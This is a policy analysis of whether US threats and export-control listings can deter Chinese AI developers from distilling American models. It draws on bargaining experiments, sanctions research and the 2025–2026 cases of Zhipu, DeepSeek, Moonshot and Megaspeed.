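Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, tested whether private threats deter challenges, using students who played for money. A "defender" faced eight "entrants" in turn. Each entrant chose whether to challenge, and the defender then chose whether to fight or give way. A third of defenders earned more by fighting. The rest earned 160 points for giving way and 70 for fighting, but fighting early could keep out later entrants, who saw what had happened before. Students first played five repetitions without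 communicating. In the next rounds, the defender had to tell each entrant privately whether it would fight. Later entrants did not see these messages, so they could not tell whether the defender had bluffed.

Defenders threatened to fight 91% of the time, and the threats deterred early entrants. The share of first entrants who challenged fell from 83% in the silent games to 38% after a threat. Among second entrants facing a defender nobody had yet tested, it fell from 100% to 52%. After that the effect disappeared, because entrants could judge the defender by its actions, and by the last rounds those who received threats were slightly more likely to challenge.

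Defenders who would have earned more by giving way also fought their first challenger about 16 percentage points more often when they had been able to threaten. That result is borderline, and the tests rest on only 16 people in each role. Everyone played the silent version first, so practice could also explain some of the change. Defenders played differently after their first silent repetition, so Tingley and Walter left out the first repetition of each version to limit this effect. They suspect that some students understood the game poorly, and that a threat showed an entrant that the defender had thought it through. Some people may also dislike breaking their word.

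The entrant who heeds a threat most is like an AI start-up that has never dealt with the US government and has no record of Washington's past behavior to go on. A private warning might deter that start-up from distilling a competitor's model. It would probably mean much less to a developer that has watched American policy for years, just as threats meant much less to later entrants in the game. The game tests only deterrence, so it has little bearing on a developer that is already distilling.

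In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) asked whether making a threat changes the person who makes it. In one version of their game, the first player can share, taking \$7 and leaving \$13 for the second, or grab, taking \$17 and leaving \$3. After a grab, the second player can accept the \$3 or punish, which leaves both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money always accepts.

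Their theory is that people who get less than they expected become frustrated, and want to hurt whoever caused it. Let $\theta$ stand for the strength of that wish. A second player who was counting on \$13 and can now get at most \$3 has a frustration of 10. Accepting is then worth

$$3 - \theta \times 10 \times 17,$$

because the other player's \$17 now grates. Punishing is worth zero, so the second player punishes if $\theta$ is above $3/170$, or about 0.018. A second player who had expected the grab all along feels no frustration and takes the \$3. A threat can therefore make itself credible. Once the sender believes that the other player took it seriously, the sender starts counting on the \$13.

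Dufwenberg and colleagues had 294 participants play such games over 20 rounds, and allowed messages in half the sessions. Messages raised the rate of sharing from 40.8% to 58.2%, but second players punished about 30% of grabs with or without them. Within the message sessions, second players in the simplest game punished 43% of grabs after threatening to and 18% after sending some other message. This gap may overstate the effect of threatening, since people who like to punish may also be the ones who threaten. Players' stated plans before their turn are better evidence, because chance alone decided who could send messages. In the same game, the average stated chance of punishing a grab was 38% without messages and 45% with them.

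A minister who has publicly warned a developer might likewise take defiance personally and push harder for a penalty. The committee that decides Entity List cases votes later and as a group, so anger should count for less there than in a decision that the president makes alone. In the silent version of the simplest game, second players also punished less often when it cost them more, punishing 65% of grabs at \$1 and 8% at \$5. Officials who list a company spend none of their own money, but they do answer for the trouble with Beijing that follows.

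### Why a believable threat can still fail

The target of a threat considers both whether it will be punished if it defies the threat and whether it will be spared if it complies. Thomas Schelling, who laid out much of the theory of coercion in the 1960s, pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it implies "And if you stop I won't."

The worked example can show how much that assurance matters. Distilling is worth $\tau = 6$ to the developer, and a listing that never ends costs it $c_T = 20$. Let $d$ be the chance of a listing if it defies Washington and $g$ the chance if it complies. Complying is better when

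$$(d - g)\,c_T > \tau,$$

so the chance of a listing has to fall by more than 30 percentage points when the developer gives in.

| Chance of listing if it defies | Chance if it complies | Payoff from defying | Payoff from complying | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | −4 | −2 | Comply |
| 70% | 10% | −8 | −2 | Comply |
| 70% | 50% | −8 | −10 | Defy |
| 90% | 65% | −12 | −13 | Defy |

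The threat in the last row fails even though it is far more credible than the one in the first. Studies that measure only how often a sender follows through would not show why.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, suspected that power itself causes this problem, because a strong state can demand more later. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 American adults to advise on an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to islands that Japan administers, and threatens American forces in the region if it refuses. Half the participants read that China was the stronger military power there, and the other half read that the United States was. All of them read that China had earlier split another island chain with Vietnam. Some read that China had since kept to the deal, and others that it had pressed Vietnam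 for more.

Participants rated on five-point scales how likely China was to apply pressure if the United States refused and if it conceded. Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by 0.40 points and lowered belief in the assurance by 0.18. A record of restraint raised belief in the assurance by 0.34 points, left belief in the threat roughly unchanged, and made participants about 13% less willing to resist. A government can therefore be known for leaving compliant targets alone without making its threats less credible.

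Power helped China overall in this experiment because it raised the credibility of China's threat more than it lowered the credibility of its assurance. But the typical participant initially thought China was about as likely as not to carry out its threat. Cebul and colleagues argue that when a target already believes the threat, more power adds little to that belief and may mostly make the assurance less credible. A Chinese developer that has watched Washington list many Chinese technology firms could be in that position. Cebul and colleagues also expect assurance to matter most when the next demand is likely to resemble the current one. A developer that agrees to stop distilling may well wonder whether Washington will object to its open-weight releases next.

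Levy, McKoy and colleagues found in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that voters punish a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in, though less than one who abandons a threat. A public promise to stay out of a war therefore has some credibility. A promise to leave a Chinese AI company alone would have much less, because few Americans would be upset if the president broke it.

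### The assurance dilemma in practice

In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on nuclear cases, Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma, because what a government does to make its threat believable undermines its promise to hold back if the target complies. Pauly studied efforts to stop nuclear programmes in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, using archives and, for Iraq, recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings. In these cases, doubts about that promise held up agreement more often than doubts about the threat. Four cases can't establish how common this is, but they give access to the targets' own reasoning, which TIES coders never had.

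South Africa refused to sign the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. The same punishment was tied to two demands, so meeting only one brought no relief. The Entity List has the same weakness, because a developer that stops distilling could still be listed for helping China's military or using smuggled chips.

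Other actors can also spoil a bargain. Before Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, Washington and London spent months keeping out those who wanted more from it. The 2015 deal with Iran came after the Obama administration separated nuclear sanctions from other sanctions, Congress accepted limits on its say over sanctions relief, and Israel decided against air strikes. A Treasury promise to an AI developer would not bind the Commerce Department, the Pentagon or Congress, each of which can push for its own penalty.

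Conceding can also incriminate the target. In the 1990s Iraq tried to admit only what it thought inspectors already knew, and it stopped making concessions once Saddam decided that nothing would end the sanctions. A developer that wanted to prove it had stopped distilling might have to reveal which accounts it had used and how much of its training data came from them, which its accusers could then use against it. British and American officials eased Libya's fear of incriminating itself by privately showing how much they already knew. Anthropic's published counts of accounts and exchanges may help a little in the same way, because an admission would reveal less that is new.

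Pauly's best example of private targets is ransomware. In 2017 the WannaCry attack locked files on some 230,000 computers and demanded \$300 to \$600 for each. A week later about 300 victims had paid. Nobody doubted that the hackers could do harm, since they had already done it, but many victims doubted that paying would bring their files back. (Some presumably had backups, so doubt can't explain every refusal.)

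The promise also has to hold after the target complies. Pauly cites research on the International Criminal Court which found that armed groups linked to indicted leaders attacked civilians less at first, then returned to their old rate when the court did not lift the indictments. A developer that reforms but stays on the Entity List would have a similar reason to relapse. However, Pauly does not think a bad record rules out later deals. Iran made its nuclear deal four years after the fall of Libya's Muammar Qaddafi, who had given up his weapons programme and then faced an American intervention.

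### Citizens and students in place of company boards

Experiments can separate factors that always occur together in real disputes, such as a sender's power and its record of restraint. They do this partly by telling participants facts that a developer would have to guess. In the island scenario, experts tell participants who is stronger and what the threat means. A Chinese company has to judge for itself whether "on the table" is a serious warning, and its government may overrule its decision.

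The participants also differ from the people who would decide how an AI developer responds to a threat. Takei and colleagues defend using the public by citing a study in which Israeli parliamentarians judged other states' resolve in largely the same way as ordinary Americans. That suggests the public can stand in for politicians, but the study doesn't cover boards of directors, who answer to investors, have lawyers to read the listing rules for them and stand to lose far more than the players in Dufwenberg and colleagues' laboratory, who took home \$23.68 on average.

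The likely direction of the error is clearer for assurance than for cheap talk. Cebul and colleagues cite research showing that experienced decision makers are more patient than the general public and better at thinking several moves ahead. The public probably focuses on the immediate threat, while a board is more likely to ask what happens in the year after it gives in. If so, the 13% effect of a record of restraint probably understates how much assurance matters to a company. Cheap-talk threats should work less well on a board than on students, because a sender gains less by showing experienced targets that it understands the game.

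## How companies respond to threatened and imposed technology restrictions

Customs records, company accounts and patent filings show what managers do when their own company's money is at stake. But governments choose which companies to threaten or put on restricted lists, so researchers have to work out what would have happened to those companies without the threat or listing.

### Whether threats make companies stock up

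A company that expects to lose a supplier has reason to buy early. *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) looks for this effect in trade between countries from 1960 to 2009. It uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance apart, and measures how far actual trade departs from the prediction during a threat or a sanction. Imposed sanctions reduced trade, while threats increased it, even for food and medicine. Afesorgbor suggests stockpiling as a possible reason.

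In *Winning the War*, a doctoral dissertation covering 180 countries from 1950 to 2005, Allen (2019) found that when an exporting country threatened sanctions, its sales to the target rose by 43%. When an importing country made the threat, trade did not change detectably. That difference is consistent with stockpiling, since only a threat to cut off supplies gives the target a reason to hoard. Targets bought 42% more from third countries during threats, so they also seem to have been lining up other suppliers.

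Some of the extra trade associated with sanctions threats may have led to the threats, since many threats grow out of trade disputes, which are probably more common between countries whose trade is growing fast. Frank (2017), in *The empirical consequences of trade sanctions for directly and indirectly affected countries*, also points to a study by Kohl and Reesink that found no significant effect of threats on trade. Even for imposed sanctions, estimates of the loss of trade range from about 10% in Frank to 58% in Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026), who use newer methods.

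The most detailed evidence contradicts the stockpiling account. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs data that record each shipment's product and country of origin. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, other countries imposed a first wave of sanctions and openly promised more. Different countries banned the same product months apart, so the researchers could compare, for example, a German machine part that would later be sanctioned with the same part from a country that never restricted it. They also accounted for anything that affected all German exports at once, such as payment problems or boycotts.

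Russian imports of products that were later sanctioned were on average already 34% lower before the ban, and 47% lower afterwards. Russian buyers bought more of these products through countries such as China and Turkey before the first ban, but Egorov and colleagues found no sign that they stockpiled goods from the sanctioning countries. Imports from countries that never restricted a product also fell if another country had already banned it. These unrestricted imports accounted for two-thirds of the estimated \$36 billion in imports lost to the later sanctions.

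These findings may conflict because the sellers differed in whether they wanted the trade to continue. Buyers can stockpile only if sellers are willing to ship, and Western exporters had little reason to invest in Russian customers they expected to lose. Nvidia, however, wanted to keep its Chinese customers. In August 2023, with tighter American controls on the way, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba reportedly ordered about \$5 billion worth of its chips. A threat against a Chinese AI developer probably leads the developer to buy as much as it can and its more nervous suppliers to start withdrawing.

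### What a listing does to a company's business

Companies on the Entity List tend to be large, and many work in industries that Beijing subsidises, so comparing them with the average Chinese company would be misleading. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compared 149 companies on the list with unlisted ones in the same industries between 2012 and 2024. They gave more weight to unlisted companies that had resembled the listed ones before the listing, and checked that the two groups had been on similar paths until then. They attributed any gap that opened afterwards to the listing.

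Listing reduced companies' revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and staff by 33%. The loss of revenue grew from 35% after one year to 82% after five, though the five-year figure comes only from companies listed before 2020. Solvency did not change significantly, so the companies seem to have shrunk without failing. However, the sample includes only companies that were still reporting accounts three years after listing, so it would miss many of those that failed.

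The revenue loss may also overstate the harm to these companies' owners. Albertson and colleagues could not see whether a listed company had moved business to a new affiliate, in which case its reported revenue would collapse while the group kept operating. Still, if Beijing were fully covering its companies' losses, as Moscow largely did for Russian firms it considered strategic, the average fall in revenue should be much smaller than the one observed.

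The method assumes that companies do not react before they are listed. The similar paths before listing suggest that most of these companies either had no warning or did little in response to it. The 58% is therefore closer to the effect of an unexpected listing than to the effect of one that was widely expected.

### Suppliers, unlisted customers and new sources

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership*, studied the same restrictions from the American side, using a database of which companies supply which. They compared suppliers that had a Chinese customer newly added to an export control list with suppliers of similar size in the same industry that also sold to China but had no newly listed customer.

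The affected suppliers also dropped unlisted Chinese customers, ending 50% to 75% more of those relationships than the comparison group, and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that an unlisted customer might be listed next, or might pass goods on to a listed one. This caution is costly for the sender. The average affected supplier lost \$857 million in market value, about \$130 billion across all of them, and the suppliers did not make up for the lost Chinese customers elsewhere within three years.

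The listed Chinese companies did better at finding replacements. They signed up Chinese suppliers as American ones left, so their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Non-American companies that already supplied them also earned more. The most prominent was ASML, which kept selling chip-printing machines to Chinese buyers for years until the Dutch government restricted the trade. The listed companies still lost a lot of revenue, probably because the new parts were worse or more expensive, or because customers were wary of buying from a blacklisted firm.

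Crosignani and colleagues describe a case that is an unusually close precedent for threats over distillation. In October 2018 the Commerce Department listed Fujian Jinhua, a maker of memory chips, and two days later prosecutors charged it with stealing trade secrets from the American company Micron. A federal judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024. The listing had by then been in force for more than five years, which shows that a listing depends little on winning in court.

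### Research spending and patents

The evidence is divided on the common claim that restrictions backfire by pushing Chinese companies to invent their own technology. Two studies of companies on China's stock exchanges support it. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that being placed on the U.S. Entity List raised companies' research intensity by 16.58% in the following year, partly through government subsidies, and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports more research spending and patent applications. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which matched companies on the list with similar companies not on it, also found a stimulus to innovation. But *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), which used matched companies from 2015 to 2022, found that neither research spending nor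 research intensity rose.

Part of the disagreement may be arithmetic. Research intensity usually means research spending divided by revenue, so it goes up when revenue falls. If a company loses 35% of its revenue in the first year and spends exactly what it did before, its intensity rises by 54%. A rise of only 16.58% would then mean that spending had fallen by about a quarter:

$$1.1658 \times 0.65 \approx 0.76.$$

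The 35% comes from a different sample, and revenue may have held up better among the stock-exchange companies. But a rise in intensity alone is poor evidence that a company is doing more research.

Patent counts can also mislead, because companies can file many trivial patents to attract subsidies. *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) therefore also measures patent quality by how often later patents cite each one. It compares 182 listed companies with unlisted ones that had similar patent records, and finds that listing reduced both the number and the quality of patents. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Companies with large patent stocks had smaller declines, and Chinese firms in fields that supply technology to restricted fields patented slightly more.

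On balance, a listing seems to hurt the listed company's research where it depends on Americans, and may help the domestic suppliers that replace American ones. The effect on suppliers matters more for later threats.

### ZTE, 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, had sold American technology to Iran and North Korea in breach of US sanctions. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to penalties of up to \$1.19 billion. The settlement included a seven-year ban on buying American goods, which the Commerce Department suspended on condition that ZTE complied with the agreement. The threat was unusually specific, because ZTE had signed a document that clearly stated both the penalty and the conditions for avoiding it.

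ZTE broke the terms of its 2017 export-control settlement with the US Commerce Department. It told officials that it had disciplined 35 employees involved in the illegal sales, when it had paid them full bonuses. In April 2018 the department activated an export ban that it had suspended under the settlement. The ban was a denial order, which is harsher than an Entity List entry because it forbids shipments outright. ZTE's phones ran on Qualcomm chips and Google's software, and the company had no substitutes ready. On 9 May, just over three weeks later, it announced that its main operations had stopped.

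Four days later, President Trump wrote that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, adding "Too many jobs in China lost". In June ZTE agreed to pay \$1 billion, put another \$400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior managers, and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States for ten years. The ban ended in July and was replaced by a suspended ten-year ban. Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, called the deal a personal favour to Xi. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final bill.

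ZTE looks like the kind of target Hovi and colleagues had in mind, one that misjudged the sender and gave way once it discovered the mistake. Its concessions were very large, and few companies have accepted foreign monitors of this kind. But other companies could also conclude that a target important enough to Beijing may get a penalty lifted through appeals to officials above the Commerce Department. Washington did not simply back down, since ZTE made a real payment, but the timing of the relief owed more to trade talks than to any reform at ZTE.

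The episode also showed Chinese companies the effects of suddenly losing supply. Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, had more time to respond. When the Commerce Department listed it in May 2019, temporary licences allowed some trade to continue, and Huawei's inventories rose by more than 70% that year. A May 2020 rule cut Huawei off from chips made abroad with American technology, but gave manufacturers 120 days to finish orders already in production. The stockpile gave Huawei well over a year of extra time. Its revenue grew by 19% in 2019 and nearly 4% in 2020, then fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand.

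### Zhipu, 2025

Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai outside China, develops the GLM family of language models. The Commerce Department added it to the Entity List in January 2025 without first publicly demanding that it change anything. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not substantially affect its business.

Zhipu lost less from the listing than it would have a few years earlier, because Washington had already barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to all Chinese companies. It lost direct access mainly to the weaker chips Nvidia could still sell in China, along with other American hardware and software. When Washington eased H200 sales a year later, Zhipu stood to gain less than its unlisted rivals.

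However, Zhipu did not depend on owning chips. Fees for computing services made up well over half of its research spending in 2024. Renting computers over the internet involves no shipment to Zhipu, so it could continue. It also kept its backers. Within about two months, state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had together committed 1.8 billion yuan, and in January 2026 Zhipu raised more than HK\$4 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

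Zhipu also kept releasing open-weight models, including GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and GLM-5 in February 2026, with further versions later that year. It advertised that GLM-5 could run on Huawei's and several other Chinese chips, but running a model is much easier than training one. In January 2026 it published GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. GLM-Image shows that training on Huawei chips can work, but it is weak evidence that Zhipu no longer needs Nvidia's, because an image generator is a smaller project than a leading language model.

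Zhipu was still short of computing power, and in early 2026 it limited sales of subscriptions to its coding service as a result. It is hard to say how much of the shortage the listing caused, because unlisted Chinese developers were short of chips too. No public evidence shows that the listing stopped Zhipu's work for the military, if that was its aim, and it did not stop the company from releasing models. Washington had listed Huawei in 2019, and Huawei had since become a chip supplier to Zhipu, which was listed in 2025.

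### What a warning gives a developer time to do

Suppose the US government announces that it may add a developer to a trade restriction list in a year. The developer can use that year in three ways, and the companies it does business with will also react.

A company can stockpile chips before a restriction takes effect. This takes little time if a seller is willing, and it immediately reduces the harm. But chips become outdated quickly, and AI developers need more of them for each new generation of models, so a stockpile probably postpones most of the harm by a year or two.

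Switching suppliers takes time, but the benefit lasts. Developers have also learned to get more from weaker chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes Tencent doing much the same with permitted chips, while some Chinese firms continued to obtain forbidden ones. Governments seem to understand that alternatives matter. *Sanctions and Alternate Markets* (Peksen and Peterson, 2016) found that the United States was less likely to threaten or sanction countries that could easily redirect their trade. The threats on record therefore fell mostly on targets that would have found it hard to switch.

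A developer can quickly rent computing capacity abroad, so a sudden listing does not disrupt it much more than an announced one. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres affects this option more than the length of any warning does.

The fourth response comes from suppliers, cloud companies and banks, which may pull back from the developer as soon as they hear the threat. In that case, a long warning does more damage than a short one. Whether this helps the state making the threat depends on whether these companies come back if the developer complies.

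In the worked example from the bargaining models, distilling was worth 6 to the developer and a permanent listing cost it 20, so it complied only if giving in cut the chance of a listing by more than $6/20$, or 30 percentage points. Suppose a year of buying ahead and switching suppliers reduces the cost of a listing to 12, and nervous suppliers have already inflicted 4 of that. The listing itself would then cost the developer only 8 more, so it would comply only if giving in cut the chance of a listing by more than $6/8$, or 75 percentage points. These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the cost of the preparations.

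| Situation | How far compliance must cut the chance of a listing |
|---|---|
| Sudden listing, no time to prepare | 30 points |
| Developer has prepared, suppliers stay | 50 points |
| Developer has prepared, suppliers have left for good | 75 points |
| Developer has prepared, suppliers will return if it complies | 25 points |

In the third row, only 8 of the cost can still be threatened, so the requirement is $6/8$. In the fourth, complying recovers the 4 for certain, so the remaining threat has to make up only 2 and the requirement falls to $2/8$. Bystanders can therefore strengthen a long-announced threat, but only if they trust the sender to leave the developer alone once it complies. The suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied dropped customers that had never been listed, so they do not seem to have had that trust.

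Switching to Chinese suppliers weakens an announced threat more than any other adjustment, because the effect lasts after the warning has expired and other developers can use the same suppliers. It also doesn't depend on any single announcement. The Commerce Department has listed an average of 140 Chinese organisations a year since 2018, according to Albertson and colleagues, so any ambitious Chinese AI developer has had years to consider that it might be listed. By the time an official names a developer, it may already have done much of its preparation, and keeping the date secret would prevent only last-minute buying.

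## American threats against Chinese AI developers, 2025–2026

DeepSeek came within one step of being added to the Entity List, apparently without any official telling it what to stop doing. In 2025 the interagency committee that decides on listings approved adding DeepSeek, CXMT and more than a hundred other companies. BIS normally publishes the names soon after such an approval, but this time it published nothing, and the decision became public only when Reuters reported it on 17 June 2026.

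Stan, summarising the report, attributes the delay to the administration's fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. Reuters also found that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to the list since October 2025. At its average rate since 2018, the department would have added about ninety in eight months.

A senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The accusation came with no demand, and the committee kept its approval secret, so DeepSeek had no threat to respond to. Washington skipped the step in the bargaining models where the target chooses whether to comply, then hesitated over whether to act.

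The Reuters report made the approval something like a threat, though probably nobody in the administration intended it as one. DeepSeek learned that only a political decision was keeping it from being listed, and it gained time to buy ahead and find other suppliers.

Approving so many companies together may also have made the decision harder to carry out. CXMT probably matters more to Beijing's plans for making its own chips than any single chatbot company does, and publishing the whole batch would have looked like an attack on Chinese industry. But BIS didn't have to publish all the names at once, so the size of the batch can't be the full explanation.

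### The trade truce and Beijing's countermeasures

In late October 2025, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend some of the heaviest measures each side had prepared against the other. Washington suspended its rule extending listings to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Beijing suspended new export controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets for electric motors, drones and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. The pause in listing Chinese companies began that month, which fits the account from Reuters's sources.

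Neither government abandoned its measure. Washington most recently extended its suspension of the subsidiaries rule by only about two months, so it can still use the rule as leverage in the next round of talks.

The weeks before the Reuters report were a bad time to publish a hundred names. In late May, Global Times said the United States was moving to implement the "preliminary outcomes" of its trade consultations with China. In June, the Pentagon listed Alibaba and BYD, and Beijing responded with its export ban on ten American companies.

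The order also bars people and organisations in other countries from passing on Chinese-made goods with military uses to the ten companies, much as American rules control re-exports. It took effect immediately, and exporters had to suspend deals already in progress. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the order was meant to protect China's national security and honour its non-proliferation commitments.

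Eight of the ten companies supply drones, aerospace equipment or military vehicles. The other two, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are trying to build an American supply of the metals that China dominates. If these two need Chinese equipment or materials, the order slows an effort that would weaken China's leverage over the United States.

If a Pentagon listing of two large companies brought that response, officials could reasonably expect a worse one to a hundred Entity List entries. In the worked example, Washington carries out no threats if it expects to lose enough by doing so.

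Fear of retaliation was probably not the only reason for the delay. Blacklisting many possible buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips would also have undone part of January's easing of the export rules. The public explanation comes from anonymous Reuters sources, and officials who wanted the listings published had an interest in blaming politics.

### The April memo and the bill in Congress

In April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that designated foreign distillation campaigns a national security threat (Maldonado 2026, *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*). The designation matters for a listing because theft from a private company might not meet the legal test by itself.

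On 15 April, Republican representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, which would give the government specific powers over distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The same day, it also passed bills to stop sales of essential chip-making equipment to China and to reward people who report export violations, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

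As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would set out the following steps:

1. Within 180 days, the State Department and other agencies would identify foreign companies that had extracted American closed models, as well as sellers of fraudulent accounts.
2. The State Department would publish the names of those responsible for attacks in the past year on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List".
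3. Within 210 days, the Entity List committee would decide by majority vote whether to list companies caught after the first assessment, along with any affiliate at least half owned by them.
4. The president could block the property of any company identified at either stage.

The deadlines and the public list would make it harder for an administration to quietly decide that a company had distilled American models and then do nothing. But the third step only requires the committee to decide whether a company "should be added". The committee had made that decision about DeepSeek, and no listing followed. Unless Congress also ordered publication, a later administration could let the committee decide and still not list the company.

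Few people in Washington seem to have expected mass sanctions under the bill. The Congressional Budget Office expected "very few additional people and entities" to be affected, according to its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It put the cost at \$35 million over five years, including five extra staff, and expected American businesses to lose little income. Existing export controls may already have cut off most of the likely targets, so the forecast is better evidence of the bill's added reach than of officials' willingness to use it.

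Four senators, two from each party, introduced a counterpart bill on 5 August (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*, 2026). One of them, Tim Scott, chairs the Banking Committee, which received the bill, but the last recorded action on it is its introduction (U.S. Senate, *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, 2026).

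By October some members of Congress were working on a milder measure. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a House proposal to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance for American companies on preventing distillation. The agency would first have to define distillation attacks, which the White House had called a security threat six months earlier.

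Neither H.R. 8283 nor its Senate counterpart appears to have become law. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill and the administration to list the Chinese labs. TIES counts a draft bill as a threat, and this one may have worried developers a little, but they could not tell from it whether or when Congress would act.

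### The threat to Moonshot

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had begun threatening sanctions by 21 July (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). The next day the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, to build the new Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Bessent's "on the table" post followed. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, also accused Chinese companies of theft, so several departments backed the complaint. Moonshot denied the accusation.

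Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was less certain, telling Bloomberg that it was too early to know whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's. When Axios asked him whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he called it "definitely a technical issue". Neither remark was about whether Moonshot copied Fable.

Five weeks earlier, Chinese developers had learned that Washington could approve a listing and leave it unpublished. Peterson found that targets are less likely to yield after a recent American backdown, which suggests that July was a poor time for a new threat. Bessent gave no date, no draft order and no clear standard for Moonshot to meet, so the company risked little by doing nothing.

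Officials also did not demand that Moonshot keep K3's weights private, and the administration backed open-weight models even as it accused the company. Whether Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule is therefore a bad test of the threat. A release would not have shown whether the company was still distilling, and a delay could have had many causes.

Moonshot still had reason to wonder whether giving up distillation would be enough to satisfy Washington. According to Axios, the administration had earlier considered listing Chinese labs because of the risks of their open models.

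Officials in Washington who wanted to punish Moonshot had to rely mostly on how it had built K3, because they had a weaker case that the model itself was dangerous. On 23 July the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint evaluation that found K3 significantly behind other frontier models in its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### What Washington imposed in November

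By mid-November Washington had imposed nothing on Moonshot, and Bessent was complaining publicly that Megaspeed had not been blacklisted either. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation over chip diversion, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. According to Inquisitr's *Scott Bessent blames Commerce for not blacklisting Megaspeed* (2026), Bessent said that the Treasury, State, Defense and the Trade Representative had supported a listing for months.

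"Commerce has the pen," Bessent said. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) presents the remark as an attack on Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. State, Defense and the Treasury hold three of the five possible votes on the Entity List committee, so a majority seems to have existed. Either the committee had not voted or Commerce had not published the result. In either case, Bessent had raised the possibility of a listing in July but, by his own account, could not get one published in November.

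Bessent also said Trump had "made it very clear" that China should not receive any Nvidia chips above the H100. But the United States had eased restrictions on the more powerful H200 in January, and a developer trying to judge American resolve would have found the two positions hard to reconcile.

The Commerce and Justice departments issued a joint statement on the Megaspeed investigation on 17 November. On 24 November, eleven days after Bessent's complaint, Commerce listed six Megaspeed companies and Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. This penalty came about two years after investigators opened the case in 2024. The publicity may have prompted the listing after months of support from other departments had failed to do so.

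The entries cover companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and officials will presume that licence applications for them should be denied, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). Because the subsidiaries rule was suspended, Commerce had to name each company separately. It did not list Alibaba itself, which develops the Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek also appear to have received neither a listing nor a Treasury sanction by the end of the month.

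A government that wants to stop chips passing through a third country also needs that country's help. Singapore is investigating Megaspeed, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong stressed that the inquiry was separate from the American one. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* reports that Singaporean authorities had earlier found no basis for prosecuting the company's former chief executive. Wong promised firm action against any company that broke Singapore's laws, which is narrower than a promise to enforce American law.

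The rule on rented computing power, in force since 19 November, applied to many more developers, and none of them could avoid it by heeding the July warning. The administration acted just as Trump was heading to Asia, which is a reason not to assume that a presidential trip always protects Chinese companies.

Within days, Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to news that appeared alongside The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, to \$7.19 an hour. If the rule caused some of that fall, it benefited American developers, whereas a listing mostly means lost sales for American suppliers. The price might have fallen for other reasons, though, and three weeks is a short time to judge.

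Alibaba expects its AI revenue growth to slow in 2027 and recover by 2028. It is relying on its own chips to reduce the long-term effect of American limits on remote computing. So even a company with Alibaba's money does not expect to replace the lost computing power quickly.

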